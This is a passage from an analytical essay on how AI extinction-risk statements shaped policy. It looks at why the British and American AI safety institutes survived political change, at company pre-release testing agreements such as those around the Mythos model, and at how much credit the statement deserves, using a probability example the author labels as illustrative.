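The report covers many risks besides extinction. Rachovitsa lists its three groups of risks as malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Malfunctions include loss of control, bias and unreliability, and the effects on society include those on jobs, privacy and the environment.

The other project is a network of government institutes, which the Biden administration launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India had followed Britain and the United States in setting up institutes. After Trump took office, the United States did not take part in the second and third joint tests, while Britain helped to lead them. Britain and the United States also proposed a new name for the network, but the other members had rejected it by November 2025. "We are doing science – and safety risks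 don't suddenly disappear," the director of the South Korean institute said.

### Why the institutes outlasted the order

A president can cancel an executive order with a signature and lose almost nothing, but a government that closes an institute loses specialists who took years to recruit and testing agreements that companies might not offer again. It also has to explain the decision to the officials who rely on the institute's results.

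The institutes had also become useful to people who did not care about extinction. AI companies liked having one office to deal with, security officials wanted to know what Chinese models could do, and British ministers wanted something to offer the US government. A new government could meet all these needs by renaming the institute and changing its instructions, which was easier than setting up a new one.

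What happened to Biden's order supports this explanation. The chief AI officer posts, which were already staffed, survived when Trump revoked the order, but the duty to report training runs did not. This is only modest evidence, because Trump also wanted agencies to adopt AI, which the officers helped them do, whereas the reports burdened companies.

However, an institute can have staff and a budget and still lose its purpose. The American centre kept its agreements but lost its director and its freedom to publish, and it may lose more of its senior staff. It still exists, but other parts of the government have taken over much of its role.

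### What remained by late 2026

| Level of effect | Late 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | High, partly because of the statements | High, mostly because of newer models and incidents |
| Official agenda | Extreme risks were the theme of an international summit | AI was still a priority, mainly as a matter of security, growth and national power |
| Wording of policy | Sunak and von der Leyen had quoted the extinction statement | Neither institute had "safety" in its name |
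| Institutions and rules | Two institutes and an American reporting duty | Two institutes with narrower remits, but no reporting duty under Biden's order and no British law on frontier developers |
| Conduct by AI companies | Promises to let outsiders test models before release | Five companies had testing agreements with the American centre, and Britain had early access to Mythos |

The statements' effect on wording was the easiest to prove in 2023, but it has lasted the least well. American officials now have to use "superintelligence", a word that campaigners usually use as a warning. Trump prefers it because he thinks it is more accurate, although he added in December 2026 that "sometimes it might be too super".

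Company conduct has changed more durably than one might expect from a few voluntary promises. The leading American labs now routinely let governments test their models before release. But the tests do not give officials the power to stop a release, and nobody has published enough about the results to show how often a company changed a model because of them. NIST mentions "voluntary product improvements" without describing any.

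### Credit after three years

The tests of Mythos in 2026 required Labour to keep the British institute, engineers to choose it over better-paid jobs, and Anthropic to share the model. Each of these decisions had its own causes, most of them later than the extinction statement. If the statement helped to create the institutes, it also contributed to the tests, and its organisers might want some credit for them. But that contribution explains less about a result the more the result also depended on later decisions.

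Attribution weakens for another reason, which is that governments might have caught up. The American institute makes a useful example. Take the earlier illustrative figure of a 20 percent chance that its creation in 2023 depended on the extinction statement. Without it, the government could still have set up a similar testing body later. Say the chance of that was 20 percent in 2024, 10 percent in 2025 under a president who disliked regulation, and 70 percent in 2026 because of Mythos. The chance that the government still owed its testing body to the statement at the end of 2026 is then

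$$0.2\times(1-0.2)\times(1-0.1)\times(1-0.7)\approx 0.04$$

or about 4 percent. These figures are invented, but there is some support for the high one. Within four months of the announcement of Mythos, the White House had settled the details of a new testing programme, and it gave a central role to the NSA, which had existed for decades.

The calculation leaves out the value of a head start. If Britain had set up its institute only after Mythos appeared, the institute would have had no experienced testers and no record of handling unreleased models safely, and Anthropic would have had little reason to give it early access. So the statement may deserve more credit for what the institute could do in April 2026 than for the institute's existence.

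People who claim such credit should be careful about what else they count. Cavanaugh and Singer write that an industry of more than 12,500 people who check AI systems has "spun up around" the British institute. They offer no evidence that the institute created those jobs, and companies would have needed some of that work anyway. If the extinction statement gets credit for the American tests, it should also get some of the blame for their secrecy, but its organisers would reasonably object that Trump's officials made that choice.
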